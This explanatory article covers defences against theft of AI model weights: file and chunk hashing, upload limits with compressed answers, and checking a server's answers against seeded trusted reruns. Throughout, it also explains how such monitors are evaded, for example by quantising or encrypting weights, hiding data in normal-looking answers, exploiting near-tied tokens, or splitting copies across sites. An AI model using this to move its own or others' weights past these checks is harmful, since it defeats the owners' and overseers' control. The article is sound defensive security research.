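If two sets of weights have the same hash, they contain the same bits, which could not plausibly happen by chance. Repeating a training run on identical machines can produce identical weights, but only with the same program, the same data in the same order and the same random starting values. Unless somebody has deliberately repeated a run this way, a match means the two sets have a common source.

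If two sets of weights match, either may be a copy of the other, or both may be copies of a third. The match also does not show when the copying happened or how many people passed the weights along. An owner who wants to establish any of this needs other evidence, such as access logs, dated signatures or testimony.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, hashed 5.69 million public model files on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million, about one in five, were exact duplicates. Many were popular models that users had re-uploaded unchanged. The hashes show which files are identical, but not whether an uploader got a file from the original publisher or from another user's copy.

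A match is far more serious when the weights are secret. If a file on an outsider's drive has the same hash as the owner's weights file, the weights have left the owner's control, even if nobody knows how.

### How one model can have several hashes

A mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match, because two files can hold the same weights and still differ in bytes that have no effect on the model.

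**Format.** A model file begins with a header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, a block of weights that the model uses together. Two formats, safetensors and GGUF, held more than 90 per cent of the data on Hugging Face in 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. Safetensors is common for training, and GGUF for running smaller versions of models. Their headers differ, so files with the same weights have a different hash in each format. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* points out that even within GGUF, editing one line of the header in a file of several gigabytes makes a storage system that compares whole files treat the file as new.

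File hashes depend on how the weights are split into files. Hugging Face recommends keeping files below 200 GB, so the example model would need at least ten files there. If its owner stores it as 40 files, none of the 40 hashes would match those of the ten files.

**Order and padding.** Software can write the tensors in any order because the header gives the position of each. Wang and colleagues found that many safetensors files list tensors alphabetically instead of in their original order. Some programs also add unused bytes so that each tensor starts at a convenient position.

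**Number type.** Converting a weight from bfloat16 to the common 32-bit format adds 16 zero bits and leaves its value unchanged. The file doubles in size and every tensor gets a new hash. Converting to fewer bits, as quantisation does, usually changes the values too. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes the resulting problem for users, who often run a quantised version of the files the publisher signed.

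An owner can avoid most of these false mismatches by converting both models to a standard form before hashing, with the same tensor names, order and number type, and no header. This does not help when the weight values have changed.

### Swapping two neurons

A neuron in a language model multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. In a tiny example network with two inputs, two neurons and one output, each neuron's function replaces a negative sum with zero.

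- Neuron 1 has incoming weights 2 and −1, and outgoing weight 3.
- Neuron 2 has incoming weights 1 and 1, and outgoing weight −2.

For the inputs 3 and 1, neuron 1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and neuron 2 computes 3 + 1 = 4. The output is 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7.

A file might store the incoming weights first and then the outgoing ones:

2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −2

Now swap the neurons, moving each one's connections with it. The file becomes

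1, 1, 2, −1, −2, 3

The output is −2 × 4 + 3 × 5, which is 7 again. The outputs match for every input, because the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. The two files still have completely different hashes.

In general, if neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ, an outgoing weight aⱼ and the function σ, the layer computes

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

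and the sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with n neurons has n! equivalent orders. Ten neurons have 3.6 million, and 10,000 neurons have a number of orders that is more than 35,000 digits long. Some networks have other equivalent forms as well. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that with functions like the one in the example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. (On a real computer, adding terms in a different order can alter the last digit or two through rounding.)

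No owner can store a hash for every equivalent version of a model. To recognise a rearranged copy, an investigator has to compare the weights or the model's behaviour in a way that does not depend on neuron order.

Owners could also use equivalent versions of the weights for defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal, credited to Shlegeris, to re-express the weights on a server at regular intervals. The model would behave the same, but fragments stolen before and after a change would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an adversary could undo the change, and they recovered a working layer of a small model using few resources. Recovering all the layers together was much harder in their tests, so the defence may still slow a thief.

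Regular re-expression would also let the owner date a theft if they kept the hash of every version. A complete stolen copy would match the hash for only one period, which would show when it was taken, provided that no backups of that version remained in use later.

### Matching tensors and chunks

Hashing smaller units makes it possible to recognise parts of a model in a file that has changed elsewhere. The units can be individual tensors, with the header ignored, or small chunks cut from the file regardless of what they contain.

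Chunks of fixed size work badly, because inserting a few bytes near the start of a file shifts the data in every later chunk and changes the hashes. Hugging Face instead uses content-defined chunking, as its *Deduplication* explains. The software slides a small window along the file and starts a new chunk wherever the bytes in the window match a certain pattern, on average about every 64 KB. An insertion changes the chunk it falls in, but later boundaries move with the data, so later chunks keep their hashes.

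How much each method recognises depends on the change:

| Change to the file | Whole-file hash | Tensor hashes | Chunk hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header edited | New | Same | Nearly all the same |
| Tensors reordered | New | Same | Nearly all the same |
| A few words added to the vocabulary | New | New for the tensors that store the vocabulary | Mostly the same |
| 16-bit weights converted to 32-bit | New | New | New |
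| Two neurons swapped in one layer | New | New for the affected tensors | New for many chunks in those tensors |
| Every weight adjusted slightly by further training | New | New | New |

Model libraries use these hashes for deduplication, which means storing identical data once and pointing to it from every place it appears. Wang and colleagues compared four levels on 1,742 models from Hugging Face, 20 TB in all:

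| Unit compared | Storage saved | Number of distinct hashes |
|---|---|---|
| File | 3.8% | 5,683 |
| Layer | 7.5% | 63,878 |
| Tensor | 11.1% | 452,109 |
| Chunk | 12.1% | 221,818,920 |

Hashing chunks found slightly more matching data than hashing tensors, but it required almost 500 times as many hashes. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, cutting the 2 TB example model into chunks and hashing them would take nearly 11 hours, compared with 25 minutes for tensors.

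The savings vary with the collection. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) found that duplicates made up only 5.72 per cent of the layer data in 900 models. In 2026 Lan and colleagues cut the storage for 2,890 models by 10.6 per cent, from 44.86 TB to 40.11 TB, by matching tensors exactly. Wang and colleagues reported that Hugging Face's chunking cut one 191 GB collection to 97 GB.

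Exact matching missed most of the resemblance between these models. Lan and colleagues cut the remaining 40.11 TB by 70.5 per cent when they stored similar tensors as differences from one another. Nearly all the models were modified versions of a few well-known ones, but the extra training had changed at least one bit in most of their tensors. An owner who relied on hashes alone would similarly miss most modified copies of a stolen model.

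A partial match can still be strong evidence. If 30 large tensors in a suspect file are bit-identical to tensors in a secret model, the file almost certainly contains part of that model. The investigator has to leave out tensors that could match for innocent reasons, such as those filled with zeros or those both models took from the same public source.

Deduplication also makes some copying nearly invisible in traffic records. When a user copies files from one Hugging Face repository to another, the system copies only the hashes, because the data is already in storage. The user gets another full copy of the model in seconds without a 2 TB transfer.

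### Looking for known files in outgoing traffic

An owner could apply the same idea with a monitor at the edge of a network. The monitor would store the hashes of all 31 million chunks in the example model, cut outgoing data into chunks in the same way and raise an alarm on a match. The list of hashes is small enough to keep in memory. False alarms would be rare once the owner had removed from the list any chunks that also occur in public files, since chunks of trained weights do not occur elsewhere by accident. A public model library could also check uploads against an owner's list, and would learn nothing useful about the weights from the hashes.

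Such a monitor would catch careless copying, such as an employee uploading the original files to a personal storage account or publishing them by mistake. It would need access to the unencrypted data, because encryption replaces every chunk with random-looking bytes that differ with each key. Some companies decrypt staff web traffic at a gateway to inspect it, but if the sender had already encrypted the file, decrypting the traffic would reveal only the encrypted version, which matches nothing on the list.

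Like other exact comparisons, the monitor misses altered data. Changing one bit gives a chunk a new hash, and ordinary changes such as quantisation affect nearly every chunk. A thief who quantised the model only to shrink the file would therefore also avoid a match. If the monitor raises no alarm for a year, the owner knows only that it detected no unaltered, unencrypted chunk of the model. Any amount of the model could still have left in other forms.

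Brown and colleagues consider a stricter inspection, which checks that everything leaving the server has the format of a normal answer to a user. A server that only answers users has predictable output, so this check could stop an encrypted file that wouldn't match any hash on a list. But they assume that a capable attacker could hide data inside normal-looking answers. The amount of data the attacker could take out would then depend on how much output the server is allowed to send.

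## Limiting how much data can leave

An upload limit caps the amount of data that may leave a protected network each day. Encrypting or altering the weights does not get them past the limit, because it depends on the number of bytes and not on their content. Upload limits suit weights unusually well because weights are much larger than most secrets. At 100 GB a day, 50 MB of source code could leave in 43 seconds, while a complete copy of the 2 TB example model would need 20 days, even if the thief used the whole limit and no answers were sent to customers. This is the best reason to expect that an owner could notice a theft of weights more easily than other thefts of data.

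### How long a copy takes to leave

The time depends on three quantities:

days to leave = size of the copy ÷ (daily upload limit × share a thief can use)

The thief's share of the daily limit is less than 1 if customers' answers use the same connection. With a limit of 100 GB a day, copying out the 2,000 GB example model takes 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days if the thief can use the whole limit, and 2,000 ÷ (100 × 0.1) = 200 days if the thief can use a tenth of it.

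| Daily limit | Thief uses all of it | Thief uses 10% | Thief uses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 200 days | 5.5 years |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 5.5 years | 55 years |

These times are for the full 2 TB. A smaller usable copy would leave sooner in proportion.

A thief normally has to choose between speed and stealth, since moving more data makes an alarm more likely. But Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a thief who can take everything at once needn't care about being caught. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief can move 2 TB out in 27 minutes, probably before anyone has responded to the alarm. A limit of 100 GB a day is about 9 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections and gives the security team days or weeks to act.

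The limit also lets the team calculate the most data an intruder could have taken, which no alarm can do. Suppose the team discovers an intruder who broke in a week ago. At most 700 GB can have left through the limited connection. That is about a third of the example model, and a model missing two-thirds of its weights does not work.

But that ceiling rises every day. Pieces of a digital file do not deteriorate, so a piece taken in March fits exactly with one taken in August, unless the owner has changed the weights in between. If the model has been running for six months and nobody knows when the intruder arrived, the limit would have allowed 18 TB to leave, or nine complete copies. Traffic records can lower that figure only if much less data left than the limit allowed.

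### Greenblatt's proposal

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks whether an owner could keep the total data a model's servers ever send out smaller than the model's weights. This would permanently guarantee that even a thief who controlled every server for the model's whole life could not get a full copy out.

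A company that spent vastly more on running its best model than on training it would be better off training a better model. Greenblatt therefore expects such a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in use as in training, and possibly fewer. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule for getting the most ability out of a training budget, developers train on about 20 tokens per weight. Most of the tokens a model processes in use are probably ones it reads, which enter the data centre rather than leave it.

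For the example model, the rule gives 20 trillion training tokens. If the model wrote that many tokens for customers, at 2 bytes each, its answers would total 40 TB, or 20 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt hoped that compression might reduce text to 0.1 bits per token, which would shrink the 40 TB to 250 GB. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would take up 2.5 TB, slightly more than the weights.

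Greenblatt also did the calculation for an imagined future model of 100 TB that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. The books would take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, or 100 TB at 1 bit per token, which is as much as the model itself. Fabien Roger ran an experiment for the post with small models and got compression below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures.

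Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, force a thief to defeat the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt also estimated about a 60 per cent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt is not a security expert, had no experts review the post, and named the ratio of output to weights as the main uncertainty.

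Later traffic estimates are evidence against the permanent guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI's models produce about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. Over six months, OpenAI's models would produce some 180 TB of text, or 18 TB after tenfold compression. That total covers all of its models, so any one of them produces less. But a reader who commented on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data centre, and 1 to 10 TB for each model. Even with the lowest output, the largest model and tenfold compression, the compressed output would exceed the size of the weights in about 100 days. The guarantee is even harder to meet for a company's cheaper models, which, as Greenblatt acknowledged, produce far more text for their size.

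If those estimates are roughly right, an upload limit buys time. How much time depends on how low the owner can set it.

### Compressing the answers

An owner cannot set the limit below the amount of data customers need. Compressing the answers before they leave reduces that amount, and text compresses much better than weights. In the design Greenblatt describes, an inner server holds the valuable model and an outer server deals with customers. Both servers also hold a weaker model whose theft the owner could accept.

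1. The outer server receives a customer's question and passes it to the inner server.
2. The valuable model writes an answer.
3. The weaker model goes through the answer and gives a probability p to each token. The inner server encodes that token in about −log₂(p) bits.
4. Only those bits cross the limited connection. The outer server runs the same weaker model, uses its probabilities to turn the bits back into text, and sends the text to the customer.

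This method of encoding is called arithmetic coding. It uses 0.15 bits for a token to which the weaker model assigned a probability of 90 per cent, 1 bit for a probability of 50 per cent, and about 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,000. The better the weaker model predicts the valuable model's output, the less data has to leave.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on real conversations between people and chatbots. (Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which uses upload limits.) Using Mistral-7B, a small public model, as the weaker model, the team compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. They then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model, on ten topics such as programming and creative writing. With the right adapter for each conversation, the ratio fell to 0.09. When software chose the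 adapter from the customer's question alone, it was 0.10. Adapters cut the ratio from 0.28 to 0.10 for programming and from 0.11 to 0.05 for role-play.

Here is what those ratios do to the time a thief needs, if customers receive 1 TB of text a day, the owner sets the limit at exactly the compressed size, and the thief uses all of it:

| Compression | Daily limit | 1 TB model leaves in | 2 TB model leaves in |
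|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 2 days |
| Weaker model alone (0.18) | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 11 days |
| With the right adapter (0.09) | 90 GB | 11 days | 22 days |

Rinberg and colleagues round the results for the 1 TB model to 1, 5 and 10 days. With software choosing the adapters, a day's text would take up 100 GB, exactly the limit in the running example. An uncompressed token takes about 15 bits in Mistral's vocabulary, so a compression ratio of 0.09 means about 1.35 bits per token, still more than 13 times the 0.1 that Greenblatt hoped for.

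The inner and outer servers must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, which is difficult in practice because language models often give very slightly different numbers on different hardware, or when a server handles several requests together. One mismatch can make the outer server decode a wrong token and then calculate every later probability from the wrong text. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code at intervals, so that a mismatch ruins only one block of the answer.

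Answers can be compressed further if the customer doesn't need the exact words. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, then compressing the results, reduced the answers to 3.4% to 3.9% of their original size. This roughly doubles the time again.

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected server drafts an answer, generates ten yes-or-no questions about it for the large model, and uses the replies to revise the draft. The protected server can also run the small model and reproduce its questions, so only the ten replies have to leave. They take up 10 bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a hard mathematics problem. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if this worked every time, a thief would need 250 days to take the 1 TB model.

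Asking the large model questions does not always work. It let the small model correct between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems it first got wrong on easier tests, and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. Sometimes the small model asked about each step of a calculation that was wrong from the start, and the large model truthfully confirmed the steps. On several of the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit there came from checking its work a second time. An owner could send a normally compressed answer whenever the questions fail, but would have to detect the failure and leave room under the limit for the longer answers. Until this fallback works reliably, an owner can't count on the 250 days.

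### Anthropic's upload limits

Anthropic has used upload limits since May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other controls it lists. The company reported a modest benefit at the time. To set any limit, its engineers had to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic added in a shorter statement that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

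Anthropic's stronger claim was a forecast that "over time" its limits would become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to take the weights before detection, even after breaking deeply into its systems. In its later descriptions, Anthropic does not say that it has reached such limits. In both its February 2026 risk report and its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it said that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". None of these descriptions gives the limit in gigabytes a day, so an outsider can't put it into the formula.

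Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, upload limits still came first among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which. The company also warned that protecting weights would get harder as it added computers from providers whose security varies.

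Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. These are also the attackers most likely to get round the limit. When it revised its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

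Anthropic has also considered cutting sensitive systems off from outside networks. According to its published roadmap of safety goals, early discussions had left the company sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to see how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". A server that answers customers has to send data out, so even on an isolated network its owner would need a narrow exit with a limit on how much can leave.

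### Copies inside the company

Companies regularly have to send their own weights to new servers, such as when they open a data centre or release a model. Sending 2 TB at 100 GB a day would take 20 days, so they need a faster route for approved transfers, and a thief who gained control of that route would escape the limit. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which normally means keeping weights at many sites. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to do.

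Each additional site that holds the weights also increases the total amount of data that can leave. If ten sites hold the example model and each may send out 100 GB a day, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have all of them in two days. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which an attacker takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers before anyone can intervene. The owner therefore has to set one limit for all the sites together or keep the weights at fewer sites.

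### Drives carried out by hand

A network limit does not count data that leaves on a drive. The whole example model fits on a pocket-sized drive, which someone could carry to the exit in minutes. Greenblatt excludes this route from the 25 per cent odds, giving a thumb drive as an example.

The post sketches a building that would make such a theft difficult. It would have thick concrete walls, metal shielding against radio signals, and a single entrance for staff, power and cables. Once training had begun, only people would leave, after being searched and scanned, and they would work in groups of five who watched one another. Metal detectors would miss a metal-free storage device, but the thief would at least need unusual equipment. To limit the data leaving by cable, Greenblatt suggests a cable that physically cannot carry data fast and several independent devices to count the outgoing data,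 built by different manufacturing processes in case one contains a hidden flaw. Someone must also check for signals that a byte counter misses, such as information encoded in the timing of messages.

Few companies work in buildings like that. Anthropic planned for six routes of attack in 2025, one of which was physical attacks, including office break-ins and coercion of employees. In October 2026 it added the physical security of its data centres to its goals and said that its work on isolated networks had not focused on matching physical controls.

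An upload limit is still useful if it makes thieves resort to physical theft. A hacker can attack a network from another country and try again after a failure, but physical theft requires somebody to enter the data centre and risk arrest. The limit does not stop an intruder from running the model on the owner's computers. Greenblatt considered that much less harmful than a full theft, since the owner can end it, but still a serious problem.

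### Pictures, sound and video

The calculations so far assume that the model writes text. A 1 MB picture uses as much of the limit as 500,000 uncompressed tokens, or about 5 million tokens after tenfold compression. A service producing 100,000 such pictures a day would use up all 100 GB. Image, sound and video files are usually compressed already, so compressing them again would save little space, and the compression that Rinberg and colleagues tested works only on text.

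If a separate model generates the images, the owner can run it on its own network with a looser limit on outgoing data and keep the language model behind a tight one. When one model generates both text and images, its limit has to be high enough for the images, which shortens the time a thief needs to copy out the weights.

### Small add-on weights

Some companies run a public model with a private adapter. Anyone can download the public model for free, so a thief needs only the adapter, which is typically 10 to 200 MB. Rinberg and colleagues consider a team whose AI tools send out about 1 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could send out a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours. Compressing the team's normal traffic to 18% of its size would extend that to about half a day, and compressing it to 9% would extend it to about a full day.

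A limit on outgoing data protects weights better when they are large relative to legitimate traffic, so it gives a small adapter little protection. At the running example's limit of 100 GB a day, an attacker could copy out the same adapter in under a minute and a half.

### Room for busy days

The shortest times in these calculations assume that the thief uses all the traffic the limit allows. One reader of Rinberg's post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, but defended using the worst case because an owner can rely on it without guessing what the thief will do. If a thief can use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft takes ten times longer. The limit is easy to check because it can be enforced with fewer than 200 lines of code, or with a cable whose bandwidth is low enough.

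The same reader also pointed out that traffic varies, so the owner has to set the limit for the busiest days. Suppose customers use 60 GB on an average day and the limit is 100 GB. A thief could send 40 GB a day without delaying any answers, and would have the example model in 50 days. Owners can reduce this slack by letting unused allowance build up. For example, the system might add 70 GB of allowance a day, up to a maximum balance of 100 GB. Customers could still use 100 GB on a busy day, but no more than 2.2 TB could leave over a month, compared with 3 TB under the simple limit. With average use of 60 GB, the slack falls from 40 GB a day to about 10 GB, and the theft takes more than six months.

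To go faster, a thief would have to use the part of the limit that carries customers' answers. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to sustain, because a large volume of fake requests would attract attention over time and real customers would complain about strange or poor answers. The thief's remaining option is to hide data in real answers that still look normal, and the share of the limit they can use then depends on how much data each answer can hide.

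## Checking a server's answers against a trusted rerun

A compromised server could hide stolen data in answers that read normally. An upload limit can't stop this, because the server has to send its answers out, but the owner can check some of them by rerunning the same prompts with the same weights on separate, trusted machines. If a rerun gives a different answer, something may have interfered with the original.

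### How the check works

The server chooses each token partly at random, guided by the scores the model gives to the possible tokens. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that a program expands into a sequence. The sequence looks random but is always the same for a given seed. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

vLLM, a widely used program for running models, chooses the token with the highest total of

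ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the token's score and g is a random number that the seed determines for that token. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score. An invented example at temperature 1 has three candidates:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| glad | 2.10 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
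| happy | 1.90 | 0.41 | 2.31 |
| pleased | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

With this seed the server should write "happy", although "glad" has the higher score.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a check with four steps:

1. A gateway between the server and its customers records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
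2. A program picks some of these records at random, in a way that the server cannot predict.
3. A trusted machine runs the model on each recorded prompt and answer, and works out which token the seed called for at every position.
4. It compares those tokens with the ones the customer received, and security staff investigate if the differences are too large.

The trusted machine reads the recorded answer in a single pass instead of writing a new one. It evaluates each token based on the words before it, so one difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing. If 1 per cent of answers carried stolen data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

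The seed makes the check much stricter because it narrows the vast number of answers a model might give to a prompt down to one. Without it, the owner could check only whether the model might have written the answer. Cryptographers can also prove that a server ran a computation correctly without repeating it, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

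The check works only if an intruder cannot control the parts it depends on. The gateway has to record everything that leaves, and nobody may alter the records afterwards. The intruder must not control the seeds either, since anyone who could choose them could leak data without causing a mismatch. The trusted machine needs its own full copy of the weights, which gives the owner one more copy to guard, but the machine can be almost completely isolated because it only needs to send out the result of each check.

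Mismatches can also expose ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

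A model adds up thousands of products to calculate each of its internal values. The GPU divides these sums into parts, and how it divides them often depends on the batch, the set of requests processed together. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. A GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same bits each time, although engineers often blame the differences on the unpredictable timing of its many processors.

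To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The answers should all have been identical at temperature 0, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

Choosing a token removes small errors in the scores, much as regeneration removes noise on a PCM line, unless two tokens are nearly tied. In the example, "happy" leads "glad" by only 0.01, so a rounding error of 0.02 could reverse them. If "happy" led by 1, the same error would not change the choice.

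When an error reverses a near-tie, the server outputs a different but ordinary token, and every later token builds on it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran the same requests through a Llama model twice, once individually and once in shared batches. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they had almost nothing in common.

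Besides batching, differences in GPUs and software also change the order in which numbers are added. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times, with the same seed, to OpenAI's 4o-mini and drew the answers as a branching tree. About 5 per cent of the points in the tree had two continuations, and 0.2 per cent had more. When they did the same with a small Llama model on their own machine, only 0.2 per cent of the points branched.

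Answers vary a little even when every copy of the weights is perfect, so an owner can't treat every mismatch as a sign of theft. An attacker could hide a leak within that variation.

### Making inference repeatable

Engineers can remove much of this noise by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But a GPU that can't adapt its method to the load is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the fixed order, and 42 seconds with the fixed order after some optimization.

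Other teams have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of about 34 per cent for SGLang, another program for running models. The SGLang team still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging. At the time, that mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, and it guaranteed identical results only for a model spread over one or two GPUs, whereas the 2 TB example model needs about 32.

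Gond and colleagues tested SGLang and found that its repeatable mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens a second. It also slowed down customers who hadn't asked for it. With 11 requests in a batch, the server wrote 931 tokens a second, but if one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to 415. They built an alternative that writes answers at full speed, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size before the customer sees them. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back and continues from that point. The alternative wrote 911 tokens a second in the same test.

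Much of that saving comes from making only some answers repeatable, but a security check needs all of them to be repeatable, because the owner must hide from the server which ones will be checked. With every answer repeatable, Gond and colleagues' system was still faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight tests, and 6 per cent slower in the other.

If reruns always matched exactly, any mismatch would point to a fault or tampering. Karvonen and colleagues expect owners to still need statistics, because large services mix different GPUs and software, and the fixes work only when the trusted machine has the same set-up as the server. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses one remaining difference, which appears when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes.

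### A ceiling on the leak per token

Some mismatches are much more suspicious than others. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the customer's token fell short of the one the seed should have produced. In the example, where that token was "happy", "glad" fell short by 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but "pleased" fell short by 0.91, which is too much for rounding to explain. In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

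Rinberg and colleagues use this to limit how much data can leak. If the check would accept k different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂(k) bits of hidden data. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and one with two carries at most 1 bit. Without the check, a server can write any token in the vocabulary, which allows about 16 bits per position. Adding up the limits for every position gives a maximum for the whole answer, whatever method the thief uses.

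The team tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. They classed a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, they classed it as suspicious if the model still ranked it among its most likely choices, and dangerous if it did not. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check kept the leak below 0.5 per cent of the data the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days if it would have taken one day without the check.

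The false-alarm rate, the share of honest tokens that the check labels dangerous, is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 per cent (10⁻²) in their abstract, but as 0.01 per cent (10⁻² per cent) in their list of contributions. At 1 per cent, a 500-token answer would contain about five false flags. At 0.01 per cent, about one answer in 20 would contain one. Even at the lower rate, an owner who checked 50 billion tokens a day would get 5 million false flags a day, so a single flag can't justify an alarm.

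The ceiling also depends on the prompts being ordinary. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual, and they don't establish how much more data could leak that way. But the ceiling already allows for an outside accomplice who knows the seed. The limit is tighter if the owner can keep the seed secret and meets some further conditions. In their experiments, about 2 per cent of positions allowed more than one token, and if there are two candidates at each, the leak is at most about 0.02 bits per token.

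### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient thief leaves very little evidence in any one answer, so the owner has to combine evidence from many. But a test that runs for months has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that can run indefinitely and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent.

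The owner first counts how many answers from a server known to be clean contain a mismatch. A mismatch means little when the top tokens were nearly tied, so the owner also counts the answers with a mismatch where the leading token was well ahead. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use seven such counts, each requiring a wider lead than the one before. For each count, they calculate q, a cautious upper estimate of how often an answer from a clean server contains a mismatch with the required lead.

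Monitoring then starts with the evidence at 1. After each new answer, the program multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The stake λ decides how strongly each answer counts, and the program sets it in advance from earlier answers. The program keeps a separate product for each of the seven conditions and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200.

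Suppose q is 0.1 and the stake stays at 2. An answer that meets the condition multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If honest answers meet the condition one time in ten, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If half the answers from a compromised server meet the condition, the evidence grows by a factor of 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24 for every two answers. It reaches about 283 after 14 answers, and the alarm would have sounded by then if all seven products had grown this way.

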